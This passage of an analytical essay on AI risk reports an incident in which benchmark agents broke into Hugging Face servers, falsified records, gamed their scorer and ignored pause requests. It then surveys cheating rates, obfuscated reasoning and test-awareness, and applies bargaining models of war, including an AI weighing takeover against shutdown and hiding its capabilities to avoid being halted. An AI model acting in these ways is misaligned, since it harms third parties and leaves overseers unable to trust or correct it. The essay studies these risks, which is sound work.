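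### Over-eagerness or a conflict of interest

The security experts Alex Stamos and Alan Woodward both said the model had done what it was asked to do. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, argued in July that getting around restrictions and into servers is exactly what systems in ExploitGym are for. He saw an unpredictable program that a company had handled carelessly, not a rogue agent. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also reads the episode mainly as a systems problem, and would prefer the dry style of an accident report to talk of agents "giddy with excitement".

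The charge of carelessness is well supported. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The evidence contradicts the claim that the agents followed orders. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* points out that ExploitGym's published instructions name the target and the weakness, and rule out unrelated methods. OpenAI has not released the exact wording it used, but METR confirms that the agents' instructions were clear on this. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Newport and the two security experts commented before METR published any of this.

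*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, offers a better description: an AI trained to succeed at tasks pursued success in ways its creators did not intend. OpenAI's review of the training supports this. It found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it.

This was over-eagerness, and it was also a conflict of interest. OpenAI was running the test to get an accurate measurement, but an agent could pass an impossible task only by making the measurement false. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, lost the security of its servers. By Bennett's standard, the agents had a real interest in passing, because they tried many ways to do it and switched to new ones when the old ones failed.

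The conflict was narrow, however. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the records, but the ones METR found were small experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer. The agents did not cling to their own existence either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the other agents would learn from the result.

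Two features do fit the older theory. First, two thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials, as instrumental convergence would predict. Second, having a modest aim did not keep the agents' use of resources modest. They had what they needed but went on for days because they were not certain it would count, like Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

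Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, single agents altered a test or looked at an answer file, whereas in this one a large group of agents worked together on long projects and tried to hide what they had done. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

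Her list of what changed is accurate, but nobody can measure how close those changes bring us to a takeover. The group was also less formidable than its size suggests. OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. In a test created after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. So such behaviour seems to depend heavily on conditions that a developer controls.

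### Differences between models

If cheating came automatically with capability, the best models would be the worst offenders. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that point the other way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
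|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Two of Google's models differ by nearly 55 percentage points, so the rate varies widely even within one company. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July had the lowest rate five months later.

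*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses a broad definition of cheating that covers both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. That could as easily be carelessness as deliberate deception. The tasks were also ordinary, so a model that rarely cheated on them might still behave badly after days of work on an impossible one.

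Small acts of cheating may also matter because they could lead to worse behaviour. In a study that Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the news site InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A low rate may also mean that a model has learned to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced this effect by penalising a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept cheating. The researchers therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on models' written reasoning.

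A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* explains that if training rewards a model for finishing the task and punishes it for visible cheating, the model earns the most by hiding its cheating. We cannot tell from one deliberate experiment how common this effect is in ordinary training. But most evidence about models' motives comes from their written reasoning, which is reliable only to the extent that they write down what they are doing.

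### From current systems to more capable ones

Models often notice when they are being tested, and this weakens good results more than bad ones. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was in a test. The Hugging Face agents spent days working out how their scorer operated, a habit OpenAI calls "metagaming". A more capable system will presumably be better at telling a test from real work. If it also has aims it would rather hide, it will behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking, so a clean record will prove little about its aims. A bad result is harder to dismiss, particularly when the damage is real, as it was at Hugging Face.

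Restraint is also easy to misread in a system that could not have succeeded anyway. METR judged that the agents in its earlier catalogue were far from able to keep a rogue operation running against a determined effort to shut it down, so the fact that they did not try to seize power is weak evidence of what agents that could seize it would do. The informative experiment would give a system a real chance to take control, but nobody can run that safely. Thorstad is right that no test has shown a model resisting shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, but tests have not shown that a model would accept shutdown in that situation either.

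The Decoder reports that AISI warns the harm from cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often than now, because more capable models could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. Even a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cases a day if a company's agents carried out a million tasks daily.

Someone would have to find those cases, and METR's experience suggests that this could become hard. Its investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse less than a week of activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR noticed no lies, but the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators said they could not be confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied.

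## Why conflicting interests do not always lead to war

Most conflicts of interest between people, companies and countries never turn violent. The fourth premise of the argument for catastrophe, however, is that if some AI systems pursue aims that clash with people's, and are strong enough to fight for them, the two sides will not settle the clash peacefully on terms that people can live with. Political scientists have a standard account of why most conflicts stay peaceful and what goes wrong when war breaks out, and Goldstein has applied it to AI.

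### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars keep happening even though both sides suffer such heavy losses. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand and avoid the losses. An explanation of a war must therefore show what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred, not only that each hoped to gain by fighting.

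Suppose people and AI systems dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's electricity. If they fight, the AI side has a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize, and the war does 0.1 of damage to each side. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to people. People should accept any share above 0.3, and the AI should accept any share above 0.5, so both sides do better than war if people get between 0.3 and 0.5. This *bargaining range* is 0.2 wide, which equals the total damage the war would do to the two sides.

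If the AI would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would make the AI lose *a* and people lose *h*, then any deal that gives the AI a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h* is better for both sides than war. Some such deal exists however different their aims are. But *a* and *h* are measured relative to the stakes, so the range is narrower when a side cares a great deal about the prize and little about its losses.

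A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses simple economic models to argue that AI systems would compromise with people. These models already treat each person as indifferent to everyone else's welfare, yet they do not predict constant fighting. The commenter assumes, though, that the parties are well informed and can negotiate successfully, which are the conditions most in doubt between people and AI.

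The model also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would prefer a guaranteed half of the prize to an even chance of all or nothing. An AI system might prefer the gamble if its goal required nearly all of the prize, making half useless to it. Finally, the model assumes that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often a serious obstacle, because the parties can add payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

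*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even if a prize cannot be divided, both sides would do better to hold a lottery for it with the same odds as a war, since this would avoid the destruction. But the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore concludes that rational parties go to war mainly because they lack information or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

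### When the two sides disagree about who would win

In the first example, both sides knew that the AI had a 0.6 chance of winning. Suppose instead that people put its chance at only 0.3. They then expect to win with probability 0.7 and insist on at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize. The AI still insists on 0.5. Together they demand 1.1, so no division satisfies both. A smaller disagreement would still have left room for a deal. If people had put the AI's chance at 0.5, they would have insisted on only 0.4, and the two demands would have totaled 0.9.

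The two sides often can't simply compare their information. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, partly because Japan had much better intelligence. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced that its army was good, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

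Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report in *Causes of War* that if each side has private information about its military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the parties can sign a binding treaty. A strong party will only accept a large share, but if claiming to be strong were enough to get one, weak parties would claim it too. A tough demand is therefore convincing only if it carries a risk of war that a weak party would not take.

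Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI, because nobody has a good way to measure how an AI system would fare in a war. Its score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. The fighting might be mostly over data and computer networks, and there are no earlier wars of that kind to learn from. Weapons designed to kill people may not work against software. Researchers also have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals. It may behave unexpectedly in new situations, and it makes decisions much faster than people do.

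Despite these difficulties, the two sides might be equally unsure and settle on the same estimate. Goldstein replies that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and that people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI as a docile tool may put humanity's chance of winning at 1 and see nothing to negotiate. Each side could also bluff, which works better when the truth is hard to check.

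On a strict view of rationality, two parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so different ways of thinking and overconfidence count as failures of reasoning. This does little to weaken the argument, because Fearon himself suspected that such failures may matter more in practice than secret information about strength. He knew of no clear case in which a leader in a crisis lowered his estimate of his own chances of victory after seeing the other side stand firm.

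An AI system may have more to gain by hiding its strength than by exaggerating it, although exaggeration is the usual worry. In a model by Mohseni, people would halt any AI system that they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare and lose little by hiding their abilities, all of them will do so, including those that care about people, because they too lose something by being halted. People would then underestimate AI when an accurate estimate mattered most. If they discovered the concealment, they could not treat it as proof of bad intentions.

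### When one side is growing stronger

War can also break out between parties that agree about the odds. Suppose the dispute covers two periods, each with a prize worth 1, and a war in the first period would settle both. People would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.05 in the second. As before, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to people. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, fighting would leave them worse off than getting nothing, so the AI could offer them nothing and they would accept. Waiting is therefore worth about 1, and people do better by attacking now.

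Yet both sides would prefer a lasting deal. If the AI could bind itself to leave people 0.7 of the prize in each period, they would get 1.4 in total. The AI would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 it could expect from war now. But the AI can't make that promise credible, because it would gain by breaking it in the second period. This is a *commitment problem*, and it can arise even if neither side is mistaken or unusually greedy. As Fearon explains, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects the other side to attack.

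Powell shows how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. In the second period the AI could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less. Even if it gave people everything else, they would get 1 + 0.15 = 1.15, which is less than the 1.3 they would need to accept a deal. A credible deal in this example requires people to have at least a 0.2 chance of winning later. In general, war results when the rising side's expected gain from fighting grows by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. The two sides have time to adjust the terms if the shift is slow, but not if it is large and sudden.

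Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large and sudden shifts in AI. Developers can make systems more capable by using more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared abruptly as systems grew, and AI increasingly helps improve AI. He compares the situation to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies or negotiate.

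The historical evidence that a shift in power alone can cause war is less clear than the arithmetic. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that fear alone caused the war. A shift in power between people and AI might also be most dangerous when either side misjudges their relative strength.

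Some bargains would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are bargains over whether an AI system may improve itself and whether people may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would make the AI somewhat stronger and better placed to demand more.

A series of small concessions may not lead to war. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's for two countries bargaining over land that also gives military strength. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the countries never fight, because the rising side always demands only as much as the other will give up without fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. So people and AI might avoid war if people allow AI modest upgrades one at a time, though people could lose much of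 their position without ever having a good moment to resist.

The off-switch is harder to bargain over because it matters so much to both sides. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns the same reward in every period and values each future period at 99 percent of the one before. In each period, there is a 1 percent chance that people will switch it off for good. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods' reward to the AI, and a takeover is worth about 99, minus the reward it loses in carrying out the takeover. The AI therefore gains from a takeover if that loss is less than about 49 periods' reward. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.1 percent, the limit would fall to about 8.

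This model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and gives the AI no chance to negotiate, so it overstates the case for fighting. But it shows that people face a commitment problem of their own. They could reduce the AI's reason to fight by promising not to use the switch, but only if the AI believed them. Removing the switch would make the promise credible, but people would then lose one of their main protections against an AI that broke its side of the deal.

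Intentions, like power, can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its rivals if it gained a decisive advantage through AI. Rivals who trusted its present aims might still doubt that it would keep them once it had overwhelming power. The same doubt applies to an AI system's promises, especially since developers retrain and replace their systems, and the new version may not share the aims of the one that made the promise.

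### Why a war might be hard to limit

Even enemies at war often observe limits, such as sparing cities and not using poison gas. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem and illustrates it with the following payoffs:

| | AI limits the war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **People limit the war** | 0.4 each | People 0, AI 0.3 |
| **People fight a total war** | People 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

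Both sides do best if both limit the war. But a side gets nothing if it holds back and the other does not, so with these numbers it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find such limits using *focal points*, solutions that stand out to everyone. If several people try to name the same positive number without talking to one another, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as focal points. Limits usually also depend on symmetry, since each side spares the other's cities and prisoners partly to protect its own.

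According to Goldstein, people and AI would lack much of this symmetry. AI systems may have no cities, borders or civilians, and there may be no equivalent of taking an AI prisoner. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill many people. A ban on biological weapons would protect people but would not benefit AI systems.

He may exaggerate the difficulty of finding a limit. People and AI systems could talk, and a system trained on human writing would know the Geneva Conventions well. Fearon doubts that a few states would struggle much with a pure coordination problem like this, since communication should solve it. The lack of symmetry is a more serious problem, because a rule that both sides understand is still weak if one of them loses nothing by breaking it.

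The absence of limits also affects whether war starts. If both sides expect a war to be total, they expect to lose more from it, which widens the range of deals that both prefer to fighting. A lack of focal points therefore makes a war worse if it happens, but not clearly more likely.

### Fighting without a government

Goldstein argues that it makes sense to speak of AI systems going to war, even though they have no state or army, because they could develop something like a government. They could vote online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and punish uncooperative systems with cyberattacks. They might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, move on to shared research and mutual protection, and eventually collect taxes. A very large corporation of AI systems could serve the same purpose.

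He adds that war does not require a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised guerrillas can do great damage, especially in a country with weak institutions. If AI systems won a civil war in such a country, they might gain a state of their own.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the second reply, because the agents that joined it had nothing resembling a government. But making peace is harder than organising an attack. None of those agents could have guaranteed that the others would stop, and a peace deal achieves little if nobody can make each side's members keep it. Goldstein treats the lack of an AI government mainly as a reason to doubt that war is possible, but it is at least as much an obstacle to preventing war.

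People are not united either. No one can sign a treaty on behalf of humanity, and a government's leaders may not suffer the consequences of a war they start. Goldstein worries that politicians might attack AI systems to distract voters from lost jobs, as some historians think Argentina's rulers started the Falklands War in 1982 to distract from problems at home. The standard models assume two unified parties, which Baliga and Sjöström count as a simplification. It is a particularly large simplification for people and AI, since some AI systems might well fight on the human side.

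### Goldstein's remedies and their costs

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, more research into how AI systems reason, and war games that involve AI. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence more like people do. These measures are among the cheapest he proposes, and most would be useful even if war were unlikely.

But better information does not always make peace more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. People might likewise learn from accurate tests that AI was about to overtake them, which would give them a reason to attack at once. If people used the results to decide which systems to halt, capable systems would also have a reason to do badly on the tests on purpose. Mohseni therefore advises against basing that decision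 on capability alone.

Goldstein suggests addressing shifts in power by limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. This deals with the commitment problem most directly, but it would delay any benefits of more capable AI. Any company or country that respected the limit could also fall behind one that did not.

The rising side may have its own reasons to accept a limit. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, to give them less reason to attack. An AI that expected people to halt it might likewise agree to restrictions, provided that people could check whether it complied. Mohseni argues that people should build any mechanism for binding AI to future terms while they can still stop its development. Later, they would have to negotiate that mechanism from a weaker position, with an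 AI that might outwit its enforcers.

Goldstein's proposals for limiting a war are stranger. Developers could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or give systems physical bodies so that they too would have something to lose. People could publish a "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, naming the data centre they would destroy for each human city that AI systems destroyed. They could also give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

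A territory would also give AI systems resources and a base, making them stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of mistake *Ethelred's trap*, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him in peace. If wealth brings power, a payment meant to prevent a war can leave the other side better able to demand more. Setting a border by creating an AI state would be very risky if the balance of power was already moving towards AI.

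Some of the remedies work against each other. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they would find it hard to combine against people, but this would also make it hard for them to agree on a common peace and keep it. He also suggests including AI systems in existing democracies or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies almost never fight one another. The evidence for that comes entirely from human states, and it is unclear how voting would work among systems that can be copied at will. His other main proposal is to give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would lose more by going to war.

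### Where the model stops applying

Goldstein sets aside AI vastly stronger than people and considers systems that could carry out cyberattacks, drone strikes or biological attacks, but that people could still seriously harm. Critics reply that superintelligence would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival state, and that people could not negotiate with it.

The comparison is only partly right. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence that pursued aims could respond to offers and threats, but people might have very little to offer or threaten. If the AI in the first example had a 0.99 chance of winning and war would reduce its payoff by only 0.001, it would leave people no more than 0.011 of the prize. The model still predicts that a deal exists, but that is no longer much reason for comfort.

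Critics also doubt that AI will stay near human level for long. If they are right, people and AI may be able to bargain as equals only briefly. The model would still be relevant, because a declining side has the most reason to act early when near-equality is brief. The fall from 0.7 to 0.05 in the second example is an extreme case of this.

A more hopeful argument draws on evolutionary biology and game theory. Species with conflicting interests seldom fight to extinction. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because they catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. On this view, greater power makes it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also to avoid or cooperate with them, so there is no particular reason to expect it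 to choose destruction.

This is a fair objection to inferring hostility from power alone. It is less convincing when both sides need the same things, as in Hawking's anthill example, and defenders of the argument accept that AI could harm people in that way. Unlike the jellyfish and other animals in these examples, people can also plan for shifts in power. They can expect AI to be far stronger in ten years and decide to attack it now, and an AI can anticipate that reasoning.

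## Whether legal rights and trade could keep the peace

One of Goldstein's proposals for preventing war, developed with the law professor Peter Salib, was to let AI systems own property and make contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that a few ordinary legal rights could keep the peace even if nobody learns how to give AI systems the right aims. The rights are meant to protect people, whatever people may owe to AI systems. Their argument concerns AI of *moderate power*, which could seriously harm people in a fight but could also lose.

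### Why both sides attack under present law

The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner may copy, alter, restrict or delete it at will, and the courts and police will back the owner. Suppose a company's AI system has aims that overlap with the company's by 40 percent, and a replacement would raise the overlap to 80 percent. The company has a reason to switch. The old system cannot pursue its own aims in its spare time or with its own money, because the company owns all its time and earnings. It therefore has a reason to resist being shut down. Since it can expect the government to side with the company, it also has a reason to disable people in general, so everyone shares the danger of a shutdown that benefits the company.

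Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI. Each side can attack, which means trying to put the other permanently out of action, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. They chose these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. People do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Mutual attack is its only *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

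The model depends on the order of its numbers, not their exact values. That order assumes that an attacker gains more than it loses from a successful attack, and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. We can therefore use the model to work out what follows if the incentives are this bad, but we need other evidence to decide whether they are.

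Two simple legal remedies fail in this game. Threatening to punish a violent AI does not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight fails because if one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

People could instead give AI systems a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. The owner could still make a system work all day on the owner's projects. In this version of the game, people either exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI either attacks or obeys:

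| | People exploit AI | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, people 3,500 | 3,000 each |

With these numbers, the right does prevent war. An exploited AI gets more by obeying than by attacking, and people get more by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. But the peace is odd, because if people left the AI alone, it would do better to attack them.

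The peace is also fragile, because the right works by moving value from people to AI. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will not obey. People must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, and it will then attack. People would have gained 5,000 from a one-sided attack, which is enough to cover both amounts. If they would have gained only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides.

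Because of the commitment problem, an AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Every protection takes something from the AI's owner, so people would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they saw the AI growing stronger.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them. An AI system could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If the customer took the vaccine and withheld the computing time, the AI could enforce the contract in court. It would also need property rights so that its owner couldn't confiscate the computing time, and the right to sue for harm so that people couldn't dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

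Unlike a bare right not to be harmed, a trade can benefit both sides. If goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, a price of 3 leaves the seller better off by 2 and the buyer by 3. Courts can also enforce a deal of this size, but they could not enforce a treaty between humanity and AI.

In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade. A successful attack still brings in 5,000, but it ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so keeping the peace is worth more than attacking.

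This sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but it could do more than that. Suppose each side values the gain from each trade at a fraction *d* of the one before. Trading forever is then worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000, and no number of further trades will make it worth more than an attack.

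The patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, peace is the better choice as long as they value a gain a year from now at more than about 80 percent of the same gain today. If they trade once a year, that figure rises to 99.94 percent, which takes extraordinary patience. Bigger gains from trade also reduce the patience required. In a second example, Salib and Goldstein set the gain from each trade at 4 and the gain from an attack at 10, so *d* only has to be above 0.6.

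The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If an AI cares about the future as much as the present but sees a 0.1 percent chance each day that people will cancel its rights or no longer have anything it wants, its *d* is 0.999. With the original numbers, it should attack.

Even if trade is valuable enough, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so there are now two equilibria, one peaceful and one violent. Economists call this an *assurance game*, because each side will keep the peace if it is sure enough that the other will. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, which would make people's peaceful intentions easier to believe.

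There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and no study can show whether AI systems would respond to trade as people do.

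### Trusting or striking first

Saklakov extends his model of the off-switch to include how people respond. People can trust an AI or pre-empt it by shutting it down, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If a takeover would leave the AI no worse off, conflict is the only equilibrium. The AI would exploit any trust, so people should shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate.

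If a takeover would leave the AI worse off, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because people who doubt the AI's intentions may still strike first. Checking its incentives could also be very hard. Saklakov points out that working out the best plan for a complex system can take an impractical amount of computation.

Patience has opposite effects in the two models. In Saklakov's, a more patient AI is more likely to fight, because a takeover makes all its future rewards safe from shutdown. In Salib and Goldstein's, it is more likely to keep the peace, because an attack brings a single prize while trade brings gains indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein's fixed prize of 5,000 may understate the gains from an attack, since an AI that won a war would presumably go on producing things. Saklakov's model leaves out the trade with people that an AI could lose by fighting. A patient AI's choice should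 depend largely on whether it could produce more with people than without them.

Extensions of Salib and Goldstein's game change the players and how much they depend on each other. The payoffs below are the AI's:

| Version of the game | AI attacks a peaceful opponent | Both stay peaceful | Can peace be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 3,000 | No |
| AI and people moderately dependent on each other | 4,000 | 3,500 | No |
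| AI and people deeply dependent on each other | 3,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| New AI and the company that built it | 1,500 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Mature AI and the company that built it | 5,000 | 4,000 | No |
| AI and a national government that relies on it | 1,800 | 3,500 | Yes |

A new AI needs its company's computers and engineers, so it would lose a great deal by attacking. Once it can run elsewhere, it no longer has that reason for restraint. The company would still prefer peace if it could count on the AI to keep it, but it can see that the AI will attack, so it should now attack as well.

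Another version gives each side a third choice. A government could manage the relationship actively, for example by granting the AI more computing power as it keeps its agreements, giving it a minority of seats in the legislature, and making sure that data centres still need human staff. The AI could, without attacking anyone, make itself useful and disruptive to remove. If both do this, each gets a payoff of 4,800, which is more than it would get by switching alone. But each of these measures could fail. Better robots could replace the human staff, and the AI could use its seats to weaken the rules meant to restrain it.

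The payoffs in all these versions are guesses. We can use them to identify conditions that favour peace, above all AI's dependence on people, but not to estimate how likely those conditions are.

### Shared law without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want to know whether they could earn a living there and whether the law would protect them from theft and violence, and they would care much less whether the inhabitants shared their values. Hanson thinks we should judge future robots the same way, and welcome capable ones that obey the law even if their values are strange to us.

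He extends this to a time when robots can do far more than people. People would then be like retired workers, who live on their savings and are protected by laws that others also rely on. If robots robbed people, they would weaken the rules that protect their own property from other robots.

This argument works only if robots cannot easily separate their own property from ours. European settlers in America and Australia enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. AI systems might likewise uphold laws that protected them but not us, particularly if they could reliably recognise one another and had little to fear from people.

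The researcher Matthew Barnett argues for giving AIs legal freedoms in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AI agents with aims of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. An agent that people can shut down or retrain whenever it reveals an unwelcome aim has a reason to hide that aim or escape. The right to own property and trade would let it pursue the aim openly. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips could earn money and buy them. This would probably work better than theft, which might get it shut down.

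Barnett adds that people would lose little from the policy if AI turned out to share human aims, because such systems could give their earnings to people. He wants to keep other controls and would not grant every right an AI asked for.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* compares granting AIs freedom to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Whatever the law permits, an AI that would gain by breaking it will look for ways to do so secretly. An AI with property might get more paperclips if it could also start a pandemic, since it cannot fall ill. The commenter thinks most people rarely make such plans because they care deeply about fitting in, and sees no reason to expect the same of AI.

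Barnett replies that people with very different preferences usually manage to live together, and cites Fearon's point that they can bargain instead of fighting. He accepts that legal rights would not restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks few systems would have that aim. The commenter answers that bargaining with an AI that can start a pandemic may amount to extortion. The AI could demand payment for not releasing the disease, and then demand more.

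Property gives an AI something to lose, but that may not be enough to deter it. Suppose an AI owns 100 units of wealth and could double it by secretly releasing a disease. If there is a 40 percent chance that people will catch the AI and take everything, it can expect to end up with 0.6 × 200 = 120 units, more than it started with. It would expect to lose wealth only if the chance of being caught were above 50 percent. A larger fine would not help, because the AI already loses everything if it is caught. Rights could therefore make monitoring more effective but could not replace it.

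### Whether people could still shut AI down

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because people would then not be allowed to shut them down. He compared it to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. He was responding to calls for AI rights in general, but his objection also applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems sue people who intentionally destroy them. Under that proposal, a company could no longer delete a system just because it had found a better one.

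However, legal rights need not remove every power to intervene. Governments can close a dangerous company or imprison a violent person, although both have rights. Salib and Goldstein also favour keeping some physical means of stopping AI, but they want to end the owner's freedom to use it at will. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier for the AI.

They also consider the worry that people could never take the rights back once AI systems became part of everyday life. They reply that if AI systems tried to seize power and failed, or did something else very frightening, people would probably unite against sharing the world with them. Because the rights are meant to keep humans safe, people could also override them for the sake of safety with fewer moral qualms than they would have about overriding other people's rights.

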